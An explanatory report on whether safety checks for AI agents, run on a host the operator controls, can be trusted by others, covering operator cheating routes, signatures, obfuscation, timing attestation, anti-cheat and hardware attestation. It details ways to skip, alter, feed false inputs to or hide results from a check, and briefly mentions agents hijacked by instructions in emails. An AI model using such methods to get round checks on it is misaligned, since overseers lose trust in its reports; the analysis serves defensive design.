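# Can safety checks that run on an untrusted host be trusted by anyone else?

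## What would it take for someone else to rely on a check that the host runs?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and carries them out through other software. Developers often add a safety check, which is code that inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, records or reports those that break a stated rule. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a check that intercepts every call the agent makes to an outside tool, compares it with 170 policy rules and seven multi-step attack patterns, and sends ambiguous cases to a language model to judge. On the project's own benchmark of 300 scenarios, the check gave the right verdict 95% of the time.

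That figure describes the check when it runs, but the host operator, the person or firm that controls the machine, can decide not to run it. The difficulty arises when a distant party, the verifier, must act on the check's result and the host operator would gain from a false one. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of developers who impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain, and of others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorize salary payouts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) raises a more mundane concern, that a developer could advertise a well-known safety check and then, without users being able to tell, skip it or run a modified copy.

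### Two firms and an order

Suppose firm A runs a purchasing agent on a server in its own office, and firm B sells components on credit. The two firms agree on a policy that no single order may exceed €20,000 and no order may take A's unpaid bills, across all its suppliers, above €100,000. A check on A's server blocks any order that breaks the policy. B receives an order with a note that it passed the check, and must decide whether to ship.

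B can test the €20,000 rule by reading the order, so the state of A's server doesn't matter for that rule. B needs A's check only for the €100,000 rule, which depends on books that B cannot see. That is also the rule A has a motive to get around if it is short of cash.

Commercial protocols already give merchants part of this job. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the merchant verifies that a shopping agent has approval to buy the specific items in an order. Kaushik, of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, describes the protocol's central object, the mandate, as a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to do. A mandate could show B whether A's agent may buy components at all, but not whether this order was compared with A's other debts.

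A can cheat in at least six ways:

- It can skip the check, send the order straight out and attach the note by hand.
- It can alter the check, for instance by raising the limit in the code to €1 million.
- It can leave the code alone and feed it false inputs, such as a ledger with half the debts missing.
- It can change the result afterwards from "blocked" to "passed".
- It can hide results. If the check blocks nine versions of an order and passes the tenth, B sees only the tenth.
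- It can run a second agent without the check, which buys from other suppliers and whose debts never reach the ledger.

Grigor and colleagues assume that the host can do much the same things. It may replace the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose results selectively. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from the US non-profit MITRE, adds a variant of skipping in which a "lying publisher" replays old evidence of good health during a breach. A could similarly reuse a pass from March, when its debts were lower.

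Turned around, the list yields separate guarantees that B might want.

| Guarantee | What B would know | Cheating it would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right code ran | The agreed check, with the agreed limits, examined the order | Skipping or altering the check |
| On the real inputs | The check read A's true ledger and the order that B received | False inputs |
| With this output | The check returned "passed" for this order | Changing the result |
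| Recently | The pass reflects A's debts now | Reusing an old pass |
| On this machine | The pass came from the server on which A's agent trades | Borrowing a pass from a machine kept clean for show |
| With nothing left out | B has every result, and no order went around the check | Hidden results, a second agent |

B can have some of these without the others. A check may run unaltered and return a genuine "passed" on a ledger that A made up. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) notes that a trusted platform module, a common security chip, can sign data but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives is correct. To confirm that the inputs are real, B would need evidence from outside A's server, perhaps a statement from A's bank.

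The machine's location determines which attacks B has to worry about. Protected hardware can report which code it started, but Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that the report contains no information about who operates the machine.

Omission is even harder to detect, because B has nothing to examine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates the integrity of a log (nobody changed the entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry), and observes that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. The signed receipts in *CATP* (2026), a design for recording what an agent had permission to do, have the same limitation. Each receipt covers one selected entry but not later entries or undisclosed logs, so every receipt B holds could be valid while A owes three times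 the limit.

The table leaves out availability because A can always switch its server off. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) concede in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one chip maker's protection for virtual machines, that no design can prevent this when the adversary controls the power switch. B loses little if it treats no response as a refusal and ships nothing without a pass. The table also leaves out the quality of the policy. If the €100,000 limit was set too high, a check that runs exactly as written will still pass orders that should have been refused.

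### Why A's own signature does not help

The obvious remedy is for A to sign the results. To see why it fails, one needs four ideas from computer security.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, it must be infeasible to find an input that yields a chosen string, or two inputs that yield the same string. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of a program by comparing the strings their copies produce.

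A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has changed it since.

The mathematics doesn't tie a key to a person. NIST remarks that anyone with a sound key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the verifier trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The signer may need a certificate of its own, which creates a chain of certificates ending at a root key that the verifier decided in advance to accept. For the keys inside processors, the root key belongs to the company that designed the chip.

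The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the hardware, the operating systems and the application software, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A component belongs to the base because its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not it deserves confidence, so the word "trusted" is slightly misleading.

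Now let A's server send B a message *m* that contains the hash of the agreed check, the order, the word "passed" and the time, together with A's signature on *m*. B verifies the signature and it is valid. An honest A produces this message by running the check and signing what comes out. A dishonest A produces it by typing "passed" and signing that. It can copy the hash from the agreed file, so including the hash costs it nothing. Both routes end in a valid signature every time, and Bayes' rule gives

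If a host can always produce a valid report, whether it ran the check or skipped it, then receiving a valid report doesn't change the odds that the check ran: P(ran | valid) / P(skipped | valid) = [P(valid | ran) / P(valid | skipped)] × [P(ran) / P(skipped)] = (1 / 1) × [P(ran) / P(skipped)].

A's signature doesn't make it any more likely that the check ran, and a certificate only confirms that the key is A's. Anyone who treats the signature as evidence of A's honesty must already trust A, which makes A part of the trusted computing base described above.

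The signature does make it hard for A to deny having made the statement if A's books come to light in a lawsuit. That helps B after B has shipped, which may be enough if the order is small and A has assets to seize.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys several products that record what agents do but leave the private key with A. In one, the agent platform signs its own receipts. In another, the operator's gateway signs them. A third, Pipelock, runs its signer as a separate process beside the agent, but the operator deploys that process, and the project had planned but not yet added an independent witness. Such records help protect B against outsiders who tamper with them in transit, but not against A.

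B would have more reason to rely on the check if A supplied evidence that it could not have produced without running it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the general principle in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet's main standards body: the layer beneath a component normally measures it, rather than the component vouching for itself. The lowest layer may have a private key that exists only inside the device's hardware, with a manufacturer's certificate for the matching public key. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor, uses this idea. It produces an attestation report, which is a signed statement of the code it loaded. Cryptographic proofs of a computation, which Grigor and colleagues also consider, aim to provide such evidence without requiring B to rely on a chip.

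### An honest host with a hijacked agent

Much work on agent security assumes that the machine's owner is honest, so its solutions do not carry over to B. The danger in that work is the agent, typically because it took text in an email or web page for instructions. The owner controls the operating system and can put the check where the agent cannot reach it.

*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes host-run checks on a data platform where agents repair broken data pipelines. The platform performs every read and write on the agent's behalf, runs the agent's code in isolated processes without internet access, and accepts the agent's changes only if they pass a test function. These protections fail if the platform's owner is the adversary, because the owner supplies the isolation and the test function.

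Figuera distinguishes the two failures in logs. In the first, a compromised agent writes false records because the code that misbehaves also writes the log. In the second, an operator with bad incentives rewrites the records before anyone else sees them. Moving the log into a separate process fixes only the first.

Zhao constructs a case that shows the same problem from an auditor's side. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its document agent sends an attachment to an outside address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server holds no permission that covers it, and the mismatch refutes the firm's claim. The auditor caught the agent by comparing three separately written records. However, the firm supplied all three. Different departments exported the gateway's and the server's records, and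 the firm also provided the agent's own log. A customer who suspected the firm itself would have no record from an independent source.

B usually cannot tell whether A is dishonest or has lost control of its server to a rogue administrator or an intruder. B does not need to know, because the check's reliability depends on what the party in control is able to do. Asad and colleagues describe the hostile host in AMD's design as a worst-case specification that implies nothing about any provider's intentions, and B can take the same view of A.

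### Three operators of rising strength

The **software-only operator** controls the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines and divides the hardware among them) and the unsigned firmware, but does not open the machine. According to Asad and colleagues, control of the hypervisor lets the operator read and write any region of the host's memory, control the virtual devices that a virtual machine uses, and pause, copy or move the virtual machine at will. On an ordinary server, these powers amount to total compromise, and one administrator can use them all remotely. A could let the agreed check finish and then overwrite the result "blocked" in memory.

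An operator with physical access can also attach equipment to the machine or alter its parts. ANSSI describes such an attacker as able to read and write physical memory without restriction, modify traffic between components and, in the most sophisticated cases, extract secrets from the protected hardware. The industry has not agreed on which physical attacks its protections should withstand. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium included basic physical attacks, such as monitoring memory traffic, in its scope and excluded long, invasive work on the chip itself. According to the 2026 primer by Asad and colleagues, AMD's threat model excludes devices inserted on the memory bus. MITRE leaves physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security.

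That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the guards at a large data centre. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that it is a little odd even there, because the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, so the model treats the same company as trusted in the first role and untrusted in the second. The exclusion is harder to justify for B, because A's server is in A's office, where the operator would ordinarily have physical access. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) grants its adversary full physical control of the machine, but assumes that the adversary still cannot forge attestation signatures. If B relies on hardware in A's office, B's assurance depends entirely on that assumption.

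The **operator helped by the hardware vendor or cloud provider** has support from further up the certificate chain. ANSSI includes in this group anyone in the manufacturer's supply chain who can copy the private keys stored in the hardware, and attackers powerful enough to coerce a supplier. MITRE describes a verification service, run by the cloud provider or the chip vendor, that can issue a valid-looking token for the wrong machine or approve evidence that the hardware would have rejected. MITRE's remedy is to accept only evidence rooted directly in the chip, which removes the service from the trusted computing base but leaves the chip's manufacturer in it.

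A valid certificate chain gives B little assurance when the party at its root may be working for A. A small importer behind on its payments could hardly persuade a chip maker to forge a report, but a government ministry buying through a domestic cloud provider might manage something similar.

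## Can software defend a check against the machine's own operator?

The cheapest remedy for B would need no special hardware. B writes the check, hides a private key in the code, and sends the program to A to run on an ordinary server. The program compares each order with A's ledger and signs "passed" only if the order follows the policy. It also periodically hashes its own code and stops if the code has changed.

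The case against this design rests on three premises:

1. A, as a software-only operator, can read and change every instruction and every byte of memory that the program uses.
2. A can simulate the program's surroundings. The program gets the time, the contents of the disk and all network traffic through the operating system, which can supply any answer A likes.
3. B sees only the messages that arrive from A's server.

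If the program can use a key, A can copy that key out of memory. A can also defeat the self-test by removing it, or by giving it an unaltered copy of the program to inspect while an altered copy handles the orders. B won't notice, because the altered copy can send every message the original would have sent.

Software can try to defend a check against the machine's operator in two ways. Obfuscation tries to make the code unintelligible even to someone who has all of it. Timing tests look for signs that the machine is being simulated, since simulating a machine usually takes longer than running one.

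### The malicious host

Computer scientists met this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from server to server on their owner's behalf, for instance to compare prices and buy a plane ticket. A server could read an agent's spending limit, alter its instructions or refuse to run it. According to a description of one research project from the period, reproduced on Grantome, agents on a server without a trusted computing base have no guarantee of running at all and cannot keep secrets such as cryptographic keys. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle surveyed whether mobile agents could make secure purchases on untrusted hosts, and concluded that malicious hosts were apparently the hardest of the agents' security problems.

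In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed a way for the host to run a function without learning what it was. The owner encrypts a function f as another function f′ and sends f′ to the host. The host applies f′ to its own data x, which it can read, and gets an encrypted version of f(x). It sends this result back to the owner, and only the owner can decrypt it. Sander and Tschudin's method covered only polynomials and similar functions, but fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009, extends the idea to any computation.

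According to *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, computing with encrypted functions works only where the code's originator alone learns the result. If the host is to receive any output, the originator needs at least a minimally trusted third party. This is a problem for safety checks, because somebody on the host has to act on the answer. For example, a check that blocks orders on A's server must produce a verdict that A's server can read.

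B could instead have the encrypted verdict sent to itself and refuse to ship without a pass. A could not then read the rule, but could still apply it to a false ledger. In a public-key scheme, A could also simply encrypt the word "passed" and send that. To rule out this forgery, B would need a proof that the ciphertext came from the right computation, which the zero-knowledge proofs discussed later can provide.

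### What obfuscation can hide

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of the code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, gave this idea an exact form. The obfuscated program O(P) must compute the same function as P and be at most polynomially larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything one can efficiently work out from the code of O(P), one could also work out by feeding inputs to P and watching the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker T there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

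|Pr[T(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(|P|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|).

Here S is given the size of P and can query P but cannot read its code, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that size.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. Their proof uses two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long. Program C returns β on input α and zeros otherwise. Program D runs any program it is given on α and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who holds working code for both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get 1. Someone who can only query the two programs cannot tell C from a program that always returns zeros without guessing a secret, and each guess has about a one in 2^k chance of being right. The proof then combines C and D into one program, which takes some extra work when programs have inputs of fixed length.

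The full theorem is stronger. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most of cryptography depends. Under that assumption, there are programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any working version, even though someone who can only query the program cannot predict a particular bit of that source better than chance. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. Barak and colleagues also construct signature schemes that are secure by the usual standard, but whose private key anyone can extract from any program that signs with it. So even if a signature scheme is secure, B cannot conclude that a key hidden in a program is safe.

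The theorem rules out a universal method, but it may still be possible to protect B's particular check. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and leave open the possibility of obfuscators for restricted classes of programs. They cite existing constructions for "point functions", which return 1 on exactly one input, much as a password check does.

They also note that obfuscation is trivial for any program that one can reconstruct exactly from queries, because its code reveals nothing that the queries don't. B's spending rule is close to that case. If the limit is a whole number of euros up to €1 million, A can find it with about 20 test orders by halving the range each time. B needs to hide the signing key rather than the limit.

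Commercial obfuscators offer no guarantee this precise. In a non-technical essay on the theorem, Barak describes the usual cycle, in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and a new one follows. He adds that surviving a test period means little, because an attacker will deliberately try the inputs that the testers didn't think of.

The 2001 work also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one an obfuscated version came from. Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would be essentially as good as any other. However, the definition guarantees nothing directly about programs that compute different functions. Two copies of B's check with different keys compute different functions because they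 produce different signatures, so the definition alone does not ensure that the key stays hidden.

Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, credits a 2013 paper by Garg, Gentry and others with setting off rapid progress in obfuscation. By 2020 researchers had a construction based on assumptions that Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, considered realistic, but he put its running time at multiple days for fairly simple calculations. Speed was still a problem in June 2026. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called the runtime "literally galactic" and said that conservative settings lead to expected runtimes longer than the lifetime of the universe.

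A fast version would be valuable to B. Buterin (2026) argues in *Obfuscation* that obfuscation combined with hashes could simulate a trusted third party for almost any protocol. B's program might then hold a key that A could not extract, and sign only orders that had passed the check. The exception Buterin gives is that an obfuscated program cannot stop itself from being copied, so it cannot by itself keep track of something like a money balance. The €100,000 rule depends on a running total of this kind. If the program stored A's debts in its own memory, A could save a copy in March and go back to it in June, erasing the debts recorded in between.

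### Timing the answer

Software-based attestation assumes that A can read everything and relies on timing instead. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The device computes a checksum over its own memory, in an order that depends on that number, and returns the result. The verifier compares the result with the checksum that the expected memory contents would produce, and measures how long the answer took. A device running altered code can still compute the right checksum, but hiding the alteration takes extra steps, which should make the answer late.

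SWATT, published in 2004, applied this method to small embedded devices. A year later, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues extended it in *Pioneer* to an ordinary computer with an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor and no special security hardware. They used it to build a detector for rootkits, malicious code that hides in the core of the operating system.

Suppose that cheating adds at least *d* milliseconds and that network delay varies by up to *j* milliseconds. A single measurement can reliably distinguish honest from altered devices only if *d* is larger than *j*. If cheating adds 2 milliseconds and network delay varies by 15 milliseconds, a late answer may be due to a busy network. B may be able to overcome this variation by asking for a longer checksum, which increases *d*.

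The assumptions about hardware are harder to satisfy. B must know exactly which processor A has, because a faster one could do the extra work in the time allowed. B must also be confident that nobody can write a quicker version of the cheating code, which is difficult to prove. A's server must get no help from another machine during the test, but B cannot see across a network which machine did the calculation, so critics of the method confine it to direct connections. These assumptions may be reasonable for a sensor that an intruder has infected remotely, but they are poor ones for a server that A bought and can replace.

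The method proved vulnerable even on sensors. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) used commercially available sensors to demonstrate two general attacks, as well as specific ones against SWATT and a related family of schemes. They argued that the schemes would be difficult to fix. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) wrote that the software-based techniques lacked concrete security guarantees, and turned to small hardware changes instead. Others have continued with software for narrower settings. For example, *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, presents a scheme for embedded devices that must meet real-time deadlines, such as those in factories and hospitals.

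### What anti-cheat software has achieved

Online games are the best-documented case of checks running on machines the adversary owns. Some players use cheats that aim for them or show them opponents behind walls, and game companies install anti-cheat software on players' computers to detect this. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that the end user here is the attacker and helps the attack succeed, whereas the victim of a virus would try to stop it.

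*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 websites that sell cheats and tested the defences of 11 popular shooting games. Cheats were on sale for every game, at roughly $10 to $240 a month, and the sites had an estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month.

Stronger defences made cheats more expensive and less dependable. Across the 11 games, the strength of the defence correlated at 0.948 with the average price of a cheat and at −0.765 with the share of time that cheats worked. Over 37 days, the average cheat for Valorant, whose anti-cheat software starts with the operating system, worked 50% of the time, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1, which had almost no protection on the player's machine. The sample is small and the strength scores come from the researchers' own tests, so the direction of the correlations deserves more weight than their exact values.

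Averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, because a cheater needs only one product that works. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one of the cheats was available for the whole period. These players also had less power than A. They ran unaltered copies of Windows, which is supposed to load only signed code into its core. Most of the leading anti-cheat programs ran there with Microsoft's signature, while the cheats had none. A software-only operator chooses the operating system, so a check on A's server would lack that advantage.

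Game companies also avoid depending on the player's machine where they can. Riot Games, which makes Valorant, has its servers decide what happens in a game and generally does not trust what the player's software reports. This helps stop cheats that make a player invulnerable, but it is less useful against cheats that reveal opponents' positions, because these read information already in the player's computer. B has the same difficulty with the debts in A's books.

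### Weak or hurried operators

A defender of software checks can reply that this argument assumes that A is unusually capable. If A is a firm that needs components by Friday, it may have no one who can take apart a protected program, and B only needs the protection to last until it decides whether to ship.

Frequent updates can make a check harder to defeat. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a system that gives each player's copy of a game a different internal layout and changes it at intervals. Cheat developers must either adapt their product to every version or write a more general one, which is harder. The 2024 study gives some idea of how long an update can delay them. After one update to a game called The Finals, half of the monitored cheats stopped working within a day. A later update took five cheats offline for two to seven days. If B sent A a new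 check with a new key every morning and accepted each key for only one day, B could shut out an operator who needed a week to extract the key. An operator with a good coding agent might need less time than those cheat developers did.

The games market also suggests that dishonest firms could pay someone else to break a safety check. Most cheaters have no special skill and rent cheats from someone who does. If thousands of firms used the same check, one capable seller could supply all the dishonest ones, lowering the price for each. A check that B wrote for a single customer would attract no such market, so A would have to bear the full cost of breaking it.

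Neither updates nor obfuscation prevents A from giving an intact check a false ledger, which takes no software skill. B can catch this by comparing the ledger with records from outside A's server, if it has them. It would have to do so before shipping the goods, or keep early orders small enough that it could absorb the loss. A game company has more time, because it can detect a cheat after a week and still ban the account, and often the computer as well.

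## How does remote attestation show what code a machine started?

A program on an ordinary server cannot keep a signing key secret from the server's operator, so remote attestation uses a key inside the hardware, called the attestation key. The hardware computes a hash of the code and settings loaded at start, called a measurement, and signs it with this key to produce an attestation report. The manufacturer has issued certificates for the key.

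Suppose A runs the check in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the server, including the hypervisor. B has the agreed code and has worked out what its measurement should be. An exchange between them goes like this:

1. A starts the virtual machine. The processor measures what it loads and keeps the result, M, where A's software cannot change it.
2. The check generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
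3. B sends A's server a challenge, which is a random number that B has never used before.
4. The check gives the processor the challenge and its own public key. The processor combines a hash of these two with M, its firmware version and its security settings, and signs everything with the attestation key.
5. A's server passes the report and the certificates to B. A can delay or discard them, but any change would invalidate a signature.

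B then verifies several things. The certificates must lead from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key, which B obtained in advance and not from A, and the manufacturer must not have revoked any of the certificates. The report must contain B's challenge, because otherwise A could be replaying an old report. Debugging must be off, because it could let A look inside the virtual machine. M must match the measurement that B expects.

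B also needs to check the firmware version. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip which loads only firmware signed by its manufacturer may still load a version with known vulnerabilities. If B accepted any version, A could install an old one and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed.

If everything is in order, B knows that the public key in the report belongs to the agreed check, and can require every "passed" to carry a signature that verifies with that key. The AI company Cohere uses the same technique to protect customers' data. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, software on the customer's side encrypts each request with a public key covered by the report, so only the attested virtual machine can read it.

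Unlike A's own signature, an attestation report can raise B's odds that A started the agreed code, if A is unlikely to be able to fake it. Suppose B thinks A has a 2% chance of getting a valid report without starting that code, perhaps by using a stolen attestation key. If a server that starts the code always produces a valid report, receiving one multiplies B's odds by 1/0.02, or 50.

The challenge shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older. If the virtual machine started in March and B sends a challenge in June, the report will be new but M will still describe what loaded in March. If an intruder used a bug to take over the check in April, M would be the same. *RFC 9683*, a guide to attestation for network equipment, describes the goal as assurance that software was authentic and unmodified when the device started, and leaves continuous checking of running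 software to other work.

### How a security chip combines measurements

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware loads a small program called a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system, which starts everything else. Each stage can measure the next before handing over control. A trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip found in most PCs and servers, stores these measurements in at least eight registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to a register. It can only "extend" the register by this rule:

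new value = Hash(old value followed by new measurement)

A toy version of the register uses simple arithmetic instead of a real hash. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader and 30 for the check.

| What starts | Register after each step |
| --- | --- |
| Firmware (12), loader (45), check (30) | 12, 29, 33 |
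| Firmware (12), loader (45), altered check (31) | 12, 29, 34 |
| Firmware (12), check (30), loader (45) | 12, 14, 43 |

If B expects 33, it will notice both the altered check and the changed order. But A could easily cheat this toy rule by loading one more component, with measurement 95, after the altered check. The register would then return to 33 (34 × 7 + 95 = 333). With a sound hash function, finding such a component is infeasible. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend version 2.0 of the TPM because version 1.2 supports only SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have found different inputs with the same hash.

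One register may combine thousands of measurements, so the computer also keeps a log that lists each one. B applies the rule to each entry in turn and compares the result with the register value that the TPM signed. A false entry would produce a different result, so the log needs no signature. B often needs the log because operating systems don't always start programs in the same order, so there may be no single correct final value. In that case, B has to check that it recognizes every entry.

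The chain must begin with code that nothing has measured. If A could replace that code, it could load an altered boot loader and record the measurement of the genuine one. Fedorkow and colleagues note that the TPM cannot prevent this. A software-only operator controls any unsigned firmware, so B needs the first code to be in permanent memory or to accept only updates signed by the manufacturer.

### Who judges the evidence

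B may not have the expertise to judge a report itself. Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, published as the IETF's *RFC 9334*, separates the tasks involved so that different parties can take them on:

| Role | Task | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
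| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Whoever publishes the agreed check |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | B, or a service that B chooses |
| Relying Party | Acts on the verdict | B |

If B uses a service, the evidence can reach that service in two ways. In the passport pattern, A's server sends its evidence to the service, receives a signed verdict and shows it to B, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. A can show the same verdict to its other suppliers. In the background-check pattern, A's server gives the evidence to B, which forwards it to the service, as an employer might contact a job applicant's former school. B can also judge the evidence itself instead of using a service.

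Cohere uses both patterns. On AMD processors, software on the customer's premises sends a fresh challenge and checks the processor's evidence directly. On Intel processors, the virtual machine gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, a service run by Intel, and the customer's software checks the token.

The passport pattern is convenient when A has many suppliers, but it creates two risks for B. The verdict may be out of date, which Cohere addresses by making its tokens valid for only a few minutes. Another machine could present the verdict as its own. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, therefore requires the attested environment to add its own signature over the service's signature.

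A background check gives B more control over freshness, but B has to reach the service when it needs an answer. A may also object because the evidence can reveal which software versions A's server runs, and therefore which known flaws the server may have.

B could guard against the dishonest verification service that MITRE describes by asking the service to attest itself. Intel offers evidence that its service runs unmodified code on genuine Intel hardware. This protects B from a dishonest employee at the service, but not from Intel, which made the hardware that the evidence depends on.

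### How the main designs differ

Voit and colleagues divide attesting hardware into security chips that record measurements, designs that protect a single process, and designs that protect a whole virtual machine. They caution that a relying party need not treat different kinds of TEE as equivalent. The TPM is in the first group. Intel SGX is in the second, and protects a region inside an ordinary program called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, and NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to graphics processors, which run most large AI models.

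| Design | What it measures | Whom B must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPM | Firmware, boot loader, operating system and settings, as each stage starts | The TPM's maker, the code that takes the first measurement, and all the privileged software on the machine |
| Intel SGX | The initial code and data of one enclave; the report also identifies the developer who signed it | Intel and the enclave's code |
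| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, with four more registers for what loads later | Intel and everything in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial contents; a virtual TPM can record what loads later | AMD and everything in the virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with separate values for its operating system core and its applications | Amazon, which designs the system, runs the hypervisor and signs the report, and the enclave's code |
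| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | The GPU's firmware and configuration, in 64 records | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD for the virtual machine that uses the GPU |

B can use a TPM to learn what A's server loaded, but the TPM does not protect the server's memory from its own operating system. If A controls software with enough privilege, A could change the verdict in memory even after a normal start. The other designs are meant to prevent this.

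SGX leaves B with the least code to examine, because the measurement covers only an enclave, which might contain little besides the check. B should compare the measurement of the code itself (MRENCLAVE), not just the developer's identity (MRSIGNER). Otherwise, A could run any enclave from the same developer, including an old version of the check with a known bug. TDX and SEV-SNP can run existing software with few changes, but B then has to know that a whole operating system is sound.

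Nitro Enclaves suit the two firms better than the table might suggest. If A rents its server from Amazon, A does not control the hypervisor or have access to the hardware, and B can rely on Amazon to keep A out of the enclave and to report on A as a third party. Amazon's report would give B much less assurance about a check that ran for Amazon's own benefit, because Amazon would both operate the machine and vouch for it.

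A GPU adds another report and another manufacturer to trust. Gu and colleagues traced this process on NVIDIA's H100. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates but replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the GPU's report and compares the report's 64 records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. These records describe the GPU and its software, so B has to use the virtual machine's measurement to find out which AI model the GPU received.

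Gu and colleagues had to assemble this account from patents, talks and experiments, because NVIDIA publishes little about the design. They found a discrepancy between NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations over which part of the GPU produces the report. They judged that the discrepancy makes no difference to users, but it illustrates how much B has to trust the manufacturer.

### Phones and personal computers

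Attestation also works on devices that people already own. An Android app can ask the phone's secure hardware to create a key and certify that the key is stored there, along with facts about how the phone started. The certificates chain to a root key held by Google. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificates on a separate server, since a compromised phone could fake the result of a check it runs itself.

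Google's Play Integrity service also provides a ready-made verdict. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the basic device verdict requires a locked boot loader and a certified version of Android, and the "strong" verdict also requires security updates from the past year. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) studied 6,281 apps that use Play Integrity and found that most requests came from third-party packages rather than the developers' own code. Many government apps still referred to the service's deprecated predecessor, SafetyNet.

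Apple's equivalent, App Attest, identifies an app instead of reporting a hash of its code. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the procedure. The developer's server sends a one-time challenge, verifies a certificate chain to Apple's root, and checks the app's identity, its version and how it was distributed. The app signs later requests with the attested key, and a counter must rise with each one so that the server can detect replays. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) extends the service to Macs running macOS 27. It also describes an approximate count of the keys attested on each device over 30 days, which can help reveal when one phone is being used to attest many altered copies of an app.

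Remote attestation is unreliable if its keys leak, as some of Android's did. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch" key from Google at the factory. Many phones shared each key, because a unique key would have let apps track individual phones. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, some manufacturers failed to protect the files that contained these keys. Anyone with a copy of a key could produce genuine-looking attestations for a phone with altered software.

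Google publishes a list of revoked certificates, which services are expected to check. Google typically adds a leaked key within several days of discovery, but can take longer if many phones depend on the key. Revoking a shared key also makes every uncompromised phone in the batch fail the check. A-SIT Plus judges that leaked keys are of little use for mass fraud, which would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and matter most where the attacker controls the device. As the host operator, A is in that position.

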